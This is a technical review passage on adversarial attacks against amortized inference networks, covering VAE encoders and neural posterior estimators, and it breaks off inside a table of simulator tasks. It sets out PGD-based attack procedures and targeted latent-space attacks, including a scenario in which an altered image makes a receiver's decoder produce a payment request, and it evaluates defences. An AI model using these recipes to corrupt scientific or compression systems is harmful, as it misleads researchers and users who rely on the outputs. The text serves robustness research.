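# Adversarial inputs to amortized Bayesian inference networks

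## What is an amortized inference network, and what does it mean to attack one?

An amortized inference network is a neural network that takes an observation and returns a probability distribution over the unknown quantities behind it. Scientists train such networks when they need to solve the same statistical problem many times, such as recovering the properties of a neuron from a voltage recording. An adversarial input is an observation that someone has altered slightly to make the network return a badly wrong distribution.

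### Bayes' rule, and paying for it once

Take a thermometer on the wall of a room. Before reading it, the occupant believes that the temperature θ is about 20 °C, give or take 1 °C; this belief is the prior, p(θ). The reading x scatters around the true temperature with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the probability of a reading given a temperature is the likelihood, p(x|θ). Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability distribution over θ after taking x into account:

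p(θ|x) = p(x|θ) p(θ) / p(x)

The denominator, called the evidence, is the probability of the reading averaged over every temperature the prior allows. If both distributions are Gaussian and the thermometer shows 22 °C, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 21.6 °C and standard deviation 0.45 °C. The reading counts four times as much as the prior because its variance is a quarter as large. The occupant can use the posterior to answer any question about θ. For example, the chance that the room is above 22 °C is 19%.

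The calculation here takes one line, but in most scientific models the evidence cannot be computed exactly. Some models exist only as simulators, programs that produce data from parameters but give no formula for the likelihood. When a likelihood is available, the classical method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior by evaluating the likelihood many times and must start again for each new observation. Amortization moves the computation up front by training a network once on a large collection of inference problems, after which each new answer takes one forward pass. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) credits this idea to Gershman and Goodman (2014).

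Training an inference network is worthwhile when it will be used many times. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) gives the example of estimating carbon dioxide from measured spectra, where running a physics model for every spectrum takes an excessive amount of computing at scale and a trained network needs far less.

Throughout, x is the observation, θ the unknown (z in a variational autoencoder), p(θ|x) the exact posterior, q(θ|x) the network's approximation to it, and δ the change an attacker makes to x.

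### Two training objectives, both averages

Both main kinds of network learn by minimizing a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(a‖b) is the average of log a − log b over values drawn from a, in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when a and b are equal, has no upper limit, and can change if a and b are swapped. For two Gaussians of equal width whose means are k standard deviations apart, it equals k²/2, so 2 nats corresponds to a shift of two standard deviations and 50 nats to a shift of ten. If the thermometer reads 22.5 instead of 22, the exact posterior moves by 0.4 nats.

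Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE). It treats each data point, say an image, as the product of hidden variables z drawn from a simple prior. A decoder network gives p(x|z), and an encoder network, the inference network here, gives q(z|x), typically a Gaussian whose mean and width the encoder computes from x. The two train together to raise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

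ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)‖p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|x)

The first term is higher when the decoder can rebuild x from the hidden values, and the second keeps those values near the prior. The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by exactly KL(q(z|x)‖p(z|x)), so raising it with the decoder held fixed brings the encoder's output closer to the exact posterior. That posterior is exact only under the learned decoder, which may describe images poorly.

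Neural posterior estimation (NPE) starts from a simulator instead. The researcher draws θ from the prior, runs the simulator to get x, repeats this many times, and trains the network to minimise the average of −log q(θ|x) over the pairs. In *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a ball thrown with fixed force at an unknown angle. They train on 1,000 simulated throws, and the network then returns a posterior for a distance of 13, 15 or 16 metres, using one pass per distance. The posterior at 13 metres has two peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent, because a low throw and a high one can land in the same place.

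Many NPE networks therefore use a normalizing flow, which passes samples from a simple distribution through a chain of invertible functions that depend on x. Because the functions are invertible, the network can both draw samples and compute the density q(θ|x), which appears in the training loss.

Up to a constant that does not depend on the network, the NPE loss equals the average of KL(p(θ|x)‖q(θ|x)) over simulated observations. The VAE's objective is likewise an average over its training data. If the simulator produces some region of inputs once in a million runs, an error of 100 nats there adds only 0.0001 nats to the loss, so training does almost nothing to remove it. A sufficiently flexible NPE network minimizes the loss only when q equals p wherever the simulator can produce data, but finite training does not reach that minimum. When observations do not resemble the simulations, *Simulation-based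 Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes amortized inference as out-of-distribution prediction, a known weakness of deep learning. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (Khoo, Prangle and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same vulnerability to NPE learning under the training distribution. An attacker can construct such inputs deliberately.

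### Checking whether a posterior is honest

The KL divergence from the exact posterior often can't be computed, because p(θ|x) is unknown. Expected coverage can be estimated from simulated pairs (θ, x) alone. For each pair, the researcher finds the smallest region that holds, say, 90% of the network's probability and checks whether the true θ lies inside. For the thermometer's posterior, that region runs from 20.9 to 22.3 °C. The network is calibrated if the regions contain the true θ in 90% of cases, and overconfident if they contain it in only 60%. Delaunoy (2024) argues in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* that overconfidence is worse for science than excess caution, because it can lead researchers to reject a correct hypothesis, while excess caution only keeps them from rejecting a wrong one.

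A network that ignores x and always returns the prior has perfect expected coverage but is useless. Because coverage is an average, a network can also have good coverage on ordinary data and still make gross errors on rare inputs. Testers can measure coverage on attacked observations instead of clean ones.

### Budgets, access and the standard attack

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an attack by the adversary's goal, the changes the adversary can make, and what the adversary knows about the model. A perturbation budget ε usually limits the changes, so the attacker may submit x + δ for any δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to each number in x, and under the ℓ2 norm, it caps the square root of the summed squared changes. In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) use ℓ2 budgets from 0.1 to 2 times the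 typical standard deviation of the simulated data. One of their tasks has a voltage trace of 200 readings, and the largest budget, if spread evenly over the trace, shifts each reading by about 0.14 standard deviations.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the network, or builds the attack on a substitute model and transfers it. White-box attacks can be much more effective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that an image classifier trained to resist attack kept 46% accuracy against the strongest white-box attacks and 64% against transferred ones on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. These figures are for a classifier, and an inference network that returns a whole distribution gives a black-box attacker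 more information per query than a classifier that returns only a label.

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Against an inference network it runs as follows:

1. Pick a small random δ within the budget. Starting from zero works badly when the objective is the divergence between the clean and attacked outputs, because that divergence is at its minimum there and its exact gradient vanishes.
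2. Compute the attacker's objective at x + δ and its gradient with respect to δ. For a flow this means estimating the divergence from samples.
3. Move δ a short step in the direction that raises the objective. The ℓ∞ version uses only the sign of each gradient component.
4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it back to the nearest allowed point.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then restart from other random points and keep the most damaging δ.

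Gloeckler and colleagues take 200 steps with five samples per step and clamp each attacked observation to the range of values in their test data. How much a small perturbation δ changes the output depends on the network's Fisher information with respect to its input.

PGD finds a damaging input but not necessarily the worst one, so a network that withstands it may still fail against a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five examples and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledge that isolated points with higher loss could exist, and their evidence comes from classification losses, not from divergences between posteriors.

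### What the attacker wants

Some attackers, and most researchers testing a network, want any large change in its output. Gloeckler and colleagues maximise KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x+δ)) within the budget. This objective compares the network only with itself, so a high value does not prove an error, because the exact posterior may have changed too.

An attacker with something to gain will more often want the network to output a particular posterior. The usual method is to pick a second observation and search for the δ that brings the network's output on x + δ as close as possible to its output on that second observation. *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak, 2022) calls this a supervised attack and the search for any large change an unsupervised one.

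A narrower attack aims to make the network answer one question falsely, whatever happens to the rest of the distribution. For a VAE, Kuzina and colleagues train a classifier on the hidden variables and alter the image until the classifier's label changes. For NPE, Gloeckler and colleagues test an attack that lowers the density at the true parameter. This requires knowing that parameter, so it works only on simulated data. An attacker could also raise the probability that q assigns to any statement about θ.

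This last aim requires only a small shift. Raising the probability that the room is above 22 °C from 19% to 50% requires a divergence of only about 0.21 nats. A defence that reduces an attack's effect from thousands of nats to one nat may therefore still leave a yes-or-no answer open to manipulation.

### Changing the observation, or changing the question

In ordinary NPE, the prior and the simulator are fixed at training time, so x is the only input an attacker can reach. Other networks also take a description of the problem as input. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) trains a single network that takes a list of prior and likelihood terms together with the observations and returns a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. Whoever writes that list controls part of the inference problem. The same is true of whoever writes the natural-language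 questions for the "scientist AI" that Bengio and co-authors propose, a non-agentic system that answers with Bayesian probabilities.

How the posterior should change depends on whether the tester alters the data or the question. A small error in the thermometer's reading should move the posterior a little. Replacing the prior mean of 20 °C with 25 °C should move it from 21.6 to 22.6 °C even though the reading has not changed, and a network that gave the same answer as before would be wrong. Listing the same prior and likelihood terms in another order should not change the posterior, because the product in Bayes' rule does not depend on the order. A tester who alters the question therefore has to work out the exact posterior for the new question before counting any change in the network's output as a failure.

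## How can the encoder of a variational autoencoder be fooled, and what protects it?

The decoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) receives only a sample of the hidden variables z (latents). An attacker who controls the encoder's output q(z|x) therefore controls the reconstructed image and the output of any other program that uses z.

### The latent-space attack

The attacker needs two images: x, which the victim intends to encode, and x_target, whose posterior the attacker wants the victim to get instead. Holding the encoder's weights fixed, the attacker searches for the change δ that minimises

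KL(q(z|x+δ) ‖ q(z|x_target)) + C‖δ‖

while every pixel of x+δ stays between black and white. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, attacked VAEs in this way. The divergence has an exact formula here, because an ordinary encoder returns a Gaussian with independent components. If the attacked image gives hidden variable j a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j, and the target image gives it m_j and t_j, the divergence is

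½ Σ_j [(μ_j − m_j)²/t_j² + σ_j²/t_j² − 1 − log(σ_j²/t_j²)]

The attacker differentiates this expression with respect to the pixels, changes δ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats until the loss stops falling. The search does not use the decoder. The digit model of Tabacof and colleagues summarises 784 pixels in 20 means and 20 standard deviations, which helps the attacker, who can adjust 784 numbers to match 40. Once the two posteriors agree, the decoder receives the samples that x_target would have produced and reconstructs the target.

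The constant C sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image. Someone attacking a classifier can raise C to the largest value that still produces the wrong label. An attack on an autoencoder has no such obvious threshold, because the reconstruction can resemble the target more or less closely. Researchers therefore run the search for many values of C, or replace the penalty with a fixed limit on ‖δ‖.

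Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, describe a scenario for such an attack. Two people save bandwidth by sharing a VAE and transmitting only the latent code z. The attacker has a copy of the VAE but cannot tamper with the transmission, so he puts an altered photograph of a kitten on a web page. The sender likes the photograph and sends it, and the receiver's decoder produces a request to pay money into the attacker's account. The sender and receiver may be the same person if the VAE is used to compress images for storage.

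### Attacks on the reconstruction, and attacks without a target

An attacker who also has the decoder can optimize the reconstruction directly. Kos and colleagues change the reconstruction term in the VAE's training objective to compare the attacked image's reconstruction with the target's. Each step of the attack then requires a pass through both the encoder and the decoder. Kos and colleagues also train a classifier on z and attack it with standard methods. This gives poorer reconstructions, apparently because the classifier sometimes assigns high confidence to values of z far from anything in the training data.

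Researchers disagreed at first about whether attacking the reconstruction works. Tabacof and colleagues could only blur the output, but Kos and colleagues call their version very successful. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Kos and colleagues found the latent-space attack the most effective and the reconstruction attack the slowest.

Kuzina and colleagues' untargeted attacks maximise a symmetric version of the KL divergence between q(z|x+δ) and q(z|x), while the maximum damage attack maximises the distance between the two reconstructions. Kuzina and colleagues also compared several measures of change, including both directions of the KL divergence and the plain distance between means, and found that none was consistently the strongest. A targeted attack is probably more worrying for someone relying on the posterior, because it produces the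 answer that would have been right for some other plausible input. An untargeted attack may well produce nonsense that a person would notice.

An attacker with access to the transmission may alter z itself. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, find that autoencoders with a deterministic encoder resist this attack better than VAEs do, but Tabacof and colleagues found VAEs slightly more resistant to altered images. Robustness to a corrupted z is evidently a different property from robustness to a corrupted x, and only the latter concerns the inference network.

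### What the early experiments found

Tabacof and colleagues tested two data sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They ran the attack on 25 random pairs of original and target, using 100 values of C for each pair. They measured the size of the change on a scale where 0 is an untouched image and 1 is the distance from the original to the target. With a change of size 1, the attacker could submit the target itself.

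Input changes of the size typical in attacks on classifiers barely altered the reconstructions. Larger changes moved the output toward the target roughly in proportion to their size, until the posteriors for the altered input and the target matched and further changes had no effect. Much smaller changes were enough to fool SVHN models than MNIST models. In ordinary classifiers attacked for comparison, the probability of the wrong class jumped suddenly from low to high, but its log-odds rose roughly in proportion to the change in the input. The conversion from log-odds to probability is steep in the middle, so a modest shift in log-odds can reverse a classifier's answer.

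A yes-or-no answer computed from z can flip while the reconstruction still looks reasonable. Kuzina and colleagues later tested attacks on MNIST that could change each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack on the encoder left the reconstructions fairly similar to the originals, at 0.70 on an image-similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. An attack with the same limit on a classifier reading z cut its accuracy from 90% to 8%.

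Two years after the first experiments, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, replaced visual inspection of the curves with a single number, the area under the curve. They plot the remaining distance to the target against the distortion of the input, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. An area near 1 means that the attacker had to distort the image heavily and still did not get close to the target. The paper also adds CelebA, a data set of celebrity face photographs, and DRAW, a recurrent VAE that encodes and generates an image over several steps and can use attention to focus on one patch at a time. The table gives the average area over the three data sets, multiplied by 100.

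| Model | Latent-space attack | Attack on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

With 16 steps, DRAW was much more vulnerable to an attack on the reconstruction than to the latent-space attack, which alone would have suggested that it was nearly immune. Attacking the reconstruction lowered the score of the version without attention from 75 to 26, level with the plainest VAE. A likely reason is that DRAW spreads the image over 16 successive sets of hidden variables, and matching all of them is harder than matching the picture they jointly produce. With attention, 16-step DRAW still led the fully connected VAE by 20 points under the attack on the reconstruction, compared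 with 70 points under the latent-space attack.

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also note that no attack reconstructed the target convincingly without visibly distorting the input. But targeted attacks like these are demanding for the attacker, so the results do not show that VAEs are safe from someone who only wants to shift one conclusion.

### Why a small change can move the encoder so far

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, attribute the weakness to how fast q(z|x) changes with x and how fast the reconstruction changes with z. If the encoder adds almost no noise, each training image gets its own nearly exact code, and the training objective doesn't require similar images to have nearby codes. The encoder and decoder can then behave like a lookup table, with gaps between the codes where the decoder was never trained to produce sensible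 output.

A model with one hidden variable, z, shows how the encoder can go wrong while the exact posterior stays the same. The decoder produces images as x = wz plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in each pixel, where w is a fixed pattern with norm 10 and z has a standard Gaussian prior. The exact posterior then has mean (w·x)/101 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. It depends on the image only through w·x, so changing the image in any direction perpendicular to w does not affect it.

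Now suppose that training has produced an encoder whose mean is (w·x)/101 + v·x, where v is a unit vector, perpendicular to w, along which the training images hardly vary. On those images v·x is close to zero, so the extra term barely affects the training objective and training does not remove it. An attacker who adds v to the image moves the encoder's mean by 1, which is ten standard deviations, or about 50 nats, but does not move the exact posterior. A change of the same size along w would move the exact posterior by one standard deviation, or half a nat.

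Defences can make the encoder less steep during training, or they can leave it alone and correct its answer afterwards.

### Overlapping posteriors and deeper hierarchies

Willetts and colleagues change the training objective to penalise the total correlation of the hidden variables. Let q(z) be the average of the encoder's posteriors over the training set. Its total correlation is the KL divergence from q(z) to the product of its marginals, KL(q(z) ‖ Π_j q(z_j)), which is zero when the hidden variables are independent under q(z). Other researchers had introduced this penalty in the β-TCVAE to make hidden variables easier to interpret. The β-TCVAE maximises the ELBO minus (β − 1) times the total correlation, so β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Willetts and colleagues use the penalty because it widens the posteriors of individual images until they overlap, and where posteriors overlap, the decoder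 has to reconstruct similar images from similar z.

Willetts and colleagues then tried the same penalty on a hierarchical VAE, in which one layer of hidden variables generates the next. In the simplest design, only the bottom layer feeds the decoder, and the penalty added little protection. They suggest this is because the attacker needed to manipulate only that layer. They therefore fed all the layers to the decoder, penalised the total correlation of the top layer, and named the result the Seatbelt-VAE.

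The tests used pictures of chairs, computer-generated 3D faces and CelebA, with ten pairs of images per data set and 50 penalty weights per pair. There were three attacks, two on the latents (one using KL divergence, the other a different distance between distributions) and one on the output. On chairs and 3D faces, raising β to its largest values multiplied the attacker's final loss on a four-layer Seatbelt-VAE by about ten million. That loss is a divergence plus a size penalty, so the factor cannot be converted into nats. The negative log-probability of the target image under the attacked z, another measure, roughly doubled. An attack that aimed only to rotate a heart shape, rather than swap one image for another, also failed.

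A high loss for the attacker means that the output missed the target, but the output may still be wrong. In the CelebA example from Willetts and colleagues, the attacker tries to turn the actor Hugh Jackman into the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The single-layer model with the penalty produces a face that doesn't look much like either of them, while the Seatbelt-VAE still produces Jackman.

Their test on classifiers comes closer to measuring damage to an inference. For classifiers reading z, an attack aimed at an image with a different label left these accuracies on SVHN and on CIFAR-10:

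| Data set | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% |
| SVHN | β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% |
| SVHN | Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary VAE | 57% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | β-TCVAE | 49% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seatbelt-VAE | 48% | 39% |

The defended models lost eight or nine points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. The penalty also blurs reconstructions. Kuzina and colleagues trained β-TCVAEs on MNIST and measured a squared reconstruction error of 579 for the ordinary VAE, 828 at β = 2 and 1,686 at β = 10. The Seatbelt-VAE loses quality more slowly as β rises. The total correlation depends on the whole data set, so estimating it also takes large training batches.

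Attackers in these tests had full access to the defended model. Against the Seatbelt-VAE they attacked every layer together, which Willetts and colleagues had found more effective than attacking the top or bottom layer alone. This was a fair attempt at an adaptive attack. But all three attacks were targeted, and the result for the single-layer β-TCVAE did not hold up well when Kuzina and colleagues tried untargeted ones. At a budget of 0.1 per pixel, their β-TCVAE scored 0.70 for similarity on MNIST, the same as the undefended VAE. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it scored 0.52 and the undefended VAE scored 0.59. They did not test the Seatbelt-VAE, so this evidence leaves open whether it is more robust than the ordinary VAE under untargeted attack.

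### Lipschitz constants and a certified radius

In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2022) wanted a robustness guarantee that would hold even against attacks not yet invented. Defences for classifiers had more than once seemed sound until someone designed a better attack. Their method limits each network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change.

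Each network consists of layers that cannot stretch distances. An iterative procedure makes every weight matrix orthonormal, and the nonlinearity between layers, which sorts values within groups, has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Multiplying each of the L layers by M^(1/L) then gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at most M, which the researcher chooses before training.

The guarantee concerns reconstructions. For an allowed distance r and a probability π, it supplies a radius R such that any change smaller than R, in the ℓ2 norm, leaves the new reconstruction within r of the old one with probability greater than π. When the encoder's standard deviations are fixed numbers σ, the argument takes four steps:

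1. If the decoder's Lipschitz constant is a, two reconstructions can be more than r apart only if the two samples of z are more than r/a apart.
2. If the constant of the encoder's mean is b, the change δ moves that mean by at most b‖δ‖. The random scatter of the two samples adds to this, and their expected squared distance is at most b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖².
3. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a multiple of its average, caps the probability of exceeding r at (b²‖δ‖² + 4‖σ‖²)/(r/a)².
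4. Setting this cap equal to 1 − π and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R = (1/b)·√((1 − π)(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²).

Barrett and colleagues also derive a bound from the tail of the chi-squared distribution and use the larger of the two bounds. Their experiments on MNIST use r = 8, π = 0.5, ten hidden variables and, in one test, ‖σ‖ = 0.1. The formula gives a certified radius of 0.22 when both Lipschitz constants are 5, and 0.05 when both are 10.

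These guarantees are small. A change of length 0.22, spread evenly over 784 pixels, alters each by 0.008, or about two of 255 grey levels. The allowed change in the output, spread the same way, is 0.29 per pixel, and the reconstruction needs to stay within it only slightly more than half the time. Barrett and colleagues also estimated the real margins with maximum damage attacks. Every estimate exceeded the certified value, often by a lot, so the bound is correct but loose. They regard some looseness as a likely consequence of making the guarantee before training.

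A guarantee about pictures also does little to limit changes in the posterior. If ten hidden variables share a ‖σ‖ of 0.1 equally, each has a standard deviation of 0.032. Within the certified radius of 0.22, the encoder's mean could still move by 1.1, or 35 standard deviations, which gives a divergence of about 620 nats. The Lipschitz constant b can be used to bound the change in the posterior directly. With fixed σ, the divergence cannot exceed b²‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of a single hidden variable. A divergence of 0.21 nats is enough to move the thermometer's yes-or-no answer from 19% to 50%. To keep the bound below that, the attacker's change would have to be shorter than 0.004, less than one-fiftieth of the radius certified for the picture.

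An adaptive attack cannot break the certificate within its radius, because the proof covers every perturbation δ of that size. Beyond the radius, the evidence is empirical. Lipschitz-constrained VAEs withstood the maximum damage attack better on average than a standard VAE. Smaller Lipschitz constants increased this advantage but worsened reconstructions. Barrett and colleagues found constants between about 5 and 10 useful with a standard Gaussian prior. Below 5, reconstructions suffered too much, and above 10, the models were about as easy to attack as standard VAEs.

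The constrained encoders also spread their codes much more widely than the prior, which could degrade images generated by sampling from the prior. Giving the KL term more weight in training reduced the problem. The tests used networks with three fully connected layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so the drawbacks of this approach on larger images remain to be measured.

### Correcting z with MCMC

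Kuzina and colleagues do not change how the model is trained. Their defense draws z from the encoder's distribution q(z|x+δ) and then runs several hundred steps of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that uses the gradient of log p(x+δ|z) + log p(z) to propose long moves and accepts or rejects each one. These steps move z toward the exact posterior p(z|x+δ) under the learned decoder, and a chain that runs long enough samples from that posterior wherever it started. Importance sampling also uses the likelihood and prior to correct a network's samples, but it reweights them instead of moving them.

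The defender does not have the clean image, so the method can help only if the exact posterior for x+δ is close to that for x. Kuzina and colleagues argue that the two are close when δ is small. If log p(z|x+δ) is expanded around x, the first-order term in the KL divergence between the two posteriors is δ multiplied by the average gradient of log p(z|x) with respect to x, taken over z drawn from p(z|x). That average is zero because it equals the gradient of the total probability, which is 1 for every x. The divergence therefore shrinks faster than ‖δ‖, and to leading order it equals ½ δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information of the exact posterior with respect to the input.

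This argument can't by itself explain why the exact posterior should be steadier than q, because the same expansion applies to any encoder that varies smoothly with x. The explanation has to be that F is much smaller for the exact posterior than for the encoder in the directions that the attacker uses. This is true in the model with the pattern w, where the exact posterior does not change along v, so MCMC would undo the attack completely.

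Kuzina and colleagues have some direct evidence that real VAEs behave similarly. They attacked an MNIST encoder 500 times and calculated the ratio of the attacked z's probability to the original z's under the exact posterior for the clean image. The unknown evidence p(x) cancels in this ratio. Five hundred steps of MCMC moved z toward more probable values, and a statistical test distinguished the distributions before and after (p = 0.029). This supports the idea that the attack exploits the encoder's shortcut, though not overwhelmingly.

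Their main theorem bounds the total variation distance between the corrected answer for x+δ and the encoder's original answer for x. Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any one statement, so it is a natural measure for yes-or-no questions. The bound is a sum of three terms:

- the distance between the MCMC samples and the exact posterior for x+δ, which falls toward zero as the chain runs longer
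- √(½ KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z|x+δ))), the movement of the exact posterior
- √(½ KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))), the encoder's error on the clean image

This reasoning can fail. A short chain may never leave the wrong region, particularly if the posterior has separate peaks. Because total variation never exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing once either KL divergence reaches 2 nats. The second term is small only when δ is small relative to the noise that the decoder assumes. If that noise is reduced from 1 to 0.1 per pixel in the model with pattern w, a change of length 1 along w moves the exact posterior by ten standard deviations, a KL divergence of 50 nats, and MCMC will accurately reproduce the shift. A budget of 0.1 per pixel on a 784-pixel image allows a change of length up to 2.8.

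The argument also assumes that the learned decoder is correct. If the decoder describes an unusual input badly, MCMC converges to a bad answer.

The published tests used 50 reference images per data set and ten starting points for each attack, and let each pixel change by at most 0.1 or 0.2 (an ℓ∞ limit). Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary VAE first and for the same VAE with MCMC second. Similarity compares the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images, and accuracy is that of a linear classifier that takes z as input. Color MNIST consists of digits in seven colours, and its accuracy is for recognising the digit.

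| Data set | Similarity, budget 0.1 | Similarity, budget 0.2 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 0.36 → 0.76 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
| Color MNIST | 0.36 → 0.96 | 0.19 → 0.90 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |

The defence improves reconstructions under attack, in some cases dramatically. It also improves them without an attack, with the squared error on MNIST falling from 579 to 478. Kuzina and colleagues' statement that their method does not reduce performance on clean inputs holds only for reconstruction. Classification of clean images became much worse, probably because the classifier had learned from the encoder's means and then received MCMC samples, which follow a different distribution. Under attack, the classifier still failed on at least three images in four. The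 defence in this form is a poor choice for a user who wants an answer computed from z. Retraining the classifier on MCMC samples might help, but would give up some of the convenience of adding the defence after training.

Training-time methods did far better on this measure. Smooth encoders, proposed by Cemgil and co-authors, are trained by attacking the encoder and penalising the resulting shift in its output. They kept 87% digit accuracy on Color MNIST at a budget of 0.2. The version trained for a budget of 0.1 kept 89% at 0.1 but only 2% at 0.2. Kuzina and colleagues took these figures from the earlier publications, where the reported reconstruction errors are about five times larger than their own VAE's. They suspect those reported values are mistaken, so it is uncertain how much smooth encoders worsen reconstruction.

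Most of the tests assumed that the attacker did not know about the MCMC step. Kuzina and colleagues also ran one adaptive attack, which maximised the distance between the MCMC-corrected codes of the clean and attacked images. It failed at small budgets, because the reconstructions were about as similar to each other as the input images were. With a large enough budget, the attack changed the digit itself instead of adding noise, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9. This also changed the exact posterior, so no inference method should return the original answer.

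The attack's failure at small budgets should be interpreted with some caution. Each step of the attack ran a fresh random chain, so the gradient was noisy, and Kuzina and colleagues suggest that this made δ harder to learn. An attacker with more computing power can average the gradient over many chains. The researchers used only PGD and acknowledge that others have developed more sophisticated adaptive attacks on classifiers. The adaptive test also measured image similarity, where the defence does best, and left out classifier accuracy.

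Many current image generators use latent diffusion, which runs in the latent space of a pretrained autoencoder, but none of the figures here comes from such a model. The largest model tested is NVAE, a deep hierarchical VAE, which Kuzina and colleagues attacked through its top layers on MNIST and CelebA. MCMC improved the similarity of its reconstructions at every budget they tried.

The defence was also slow. Encoding an MNIST image took 0.0001 seconds without it and 0.05 seconds with 500 steps. For NVAE on CelebA, the time per image rose from 0.43 seconds to 63 seconds with 1,000 steps. On the small models, most of the benefit came within the first 100 steps. If the same holds for NVAE, 100 steps would take 6.5 seconds per image. The defender would still have to run a new chain for every image, which the encoder was trained to avoid.

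## How much damage do attacks do to neural posterior estimators?

In neural posterior estimation (NPE), researchers draw their scientific conclusions directly from the network's output. Most of the evidence on attacks against these networks comes from one study by Gloeckler and colleagues (ICML 2023). They attacked networks trained on six benchmark simulators and on a model of a nerve circuit in a crab. Changes to the data that were hardly visible in a plot produced narrow posteriors centred on the wrong parameters.

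### Attacking a normalizing flow

The attacker chooses a perturbation δ with bounded ℓ2 norm to maximise KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x+δ)). This divergence has no exact formula for a normalizing flow, as it does for the Gaussian encoder of a VAE, so the attacker estimates it by sampling.

At each of the 200 steps, Gloeckler and colleagues draw five parameter values from the network's posterior for the clean data and compute how much less probable these values are under the posterior for the altered data. They then move δ in the direction that makes the values even less probable under the altered data's posterior. They estimate the final divergence from 256 samples.

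The attack's gradients come from reparameterised sampling. A flow computes each sample as θ = f(u; x), where u is random noise, so for a fixed u the sample is a smooth function of x and can be differentiated. This matters most when the attacker maximises the reverse divergence, KL(q(θ|x+δ)‖q(θ|x)), because the samples then come from the altered posterior and depend on δ. In the original direction, KL(q(θ|x)‖q(θ|x+δ)), the samples don't depend on δ, and the gradient reaches δ through the density log q(θ|x+δ).

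Five samples give a noisy gradient, and PGD may not find the worst input even with an exact one. The reported damage is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the network's weights could do within the same budget.

### The simulators and the budgets

Gloeckler and colleagues chose tasks with more numbers in each observation instead of the established benchmark for simulation-based inference, because these tasks might be easier to attack. The results may therefore overstate the danger for problems with only a few measurements. Each task used a masked autoregressive flow, a network that generates the parameters one at a time, each depending on those before it. For the three tasks with the largest observations, another network first compressed the data to 50 numbers.

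The table lists the tasks. The noise column gives the typical length of the noise that the simulator adds to an observation, which is the noise's standard deviation times the square root of the number of values. This length is directly comparable to the largest budget, in the last column.

| Task | What an observation is | Unknown parameters | Numbers per observation | Typical noise length | Largest budget |
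|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | Each parameter multiplied by a fixed number, plus noise | 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 2.13 |
| Lotka–Volterra | Predator and prey populations at 50 times | 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| VAE decoder | Image of a handwritten digit | 3 | 784 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | Voltage of a nerve cell at 200 times | 7 | 200 | 1.4 | 36.5 |
| SIR | Number of infected people at 50 times | 2 | 50 | about 20% of each value | 0.60 |
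| Spatial SIR | Infection test results on a 30 × 30 grid | 2 | 900 | varies by cell | 0.45 |

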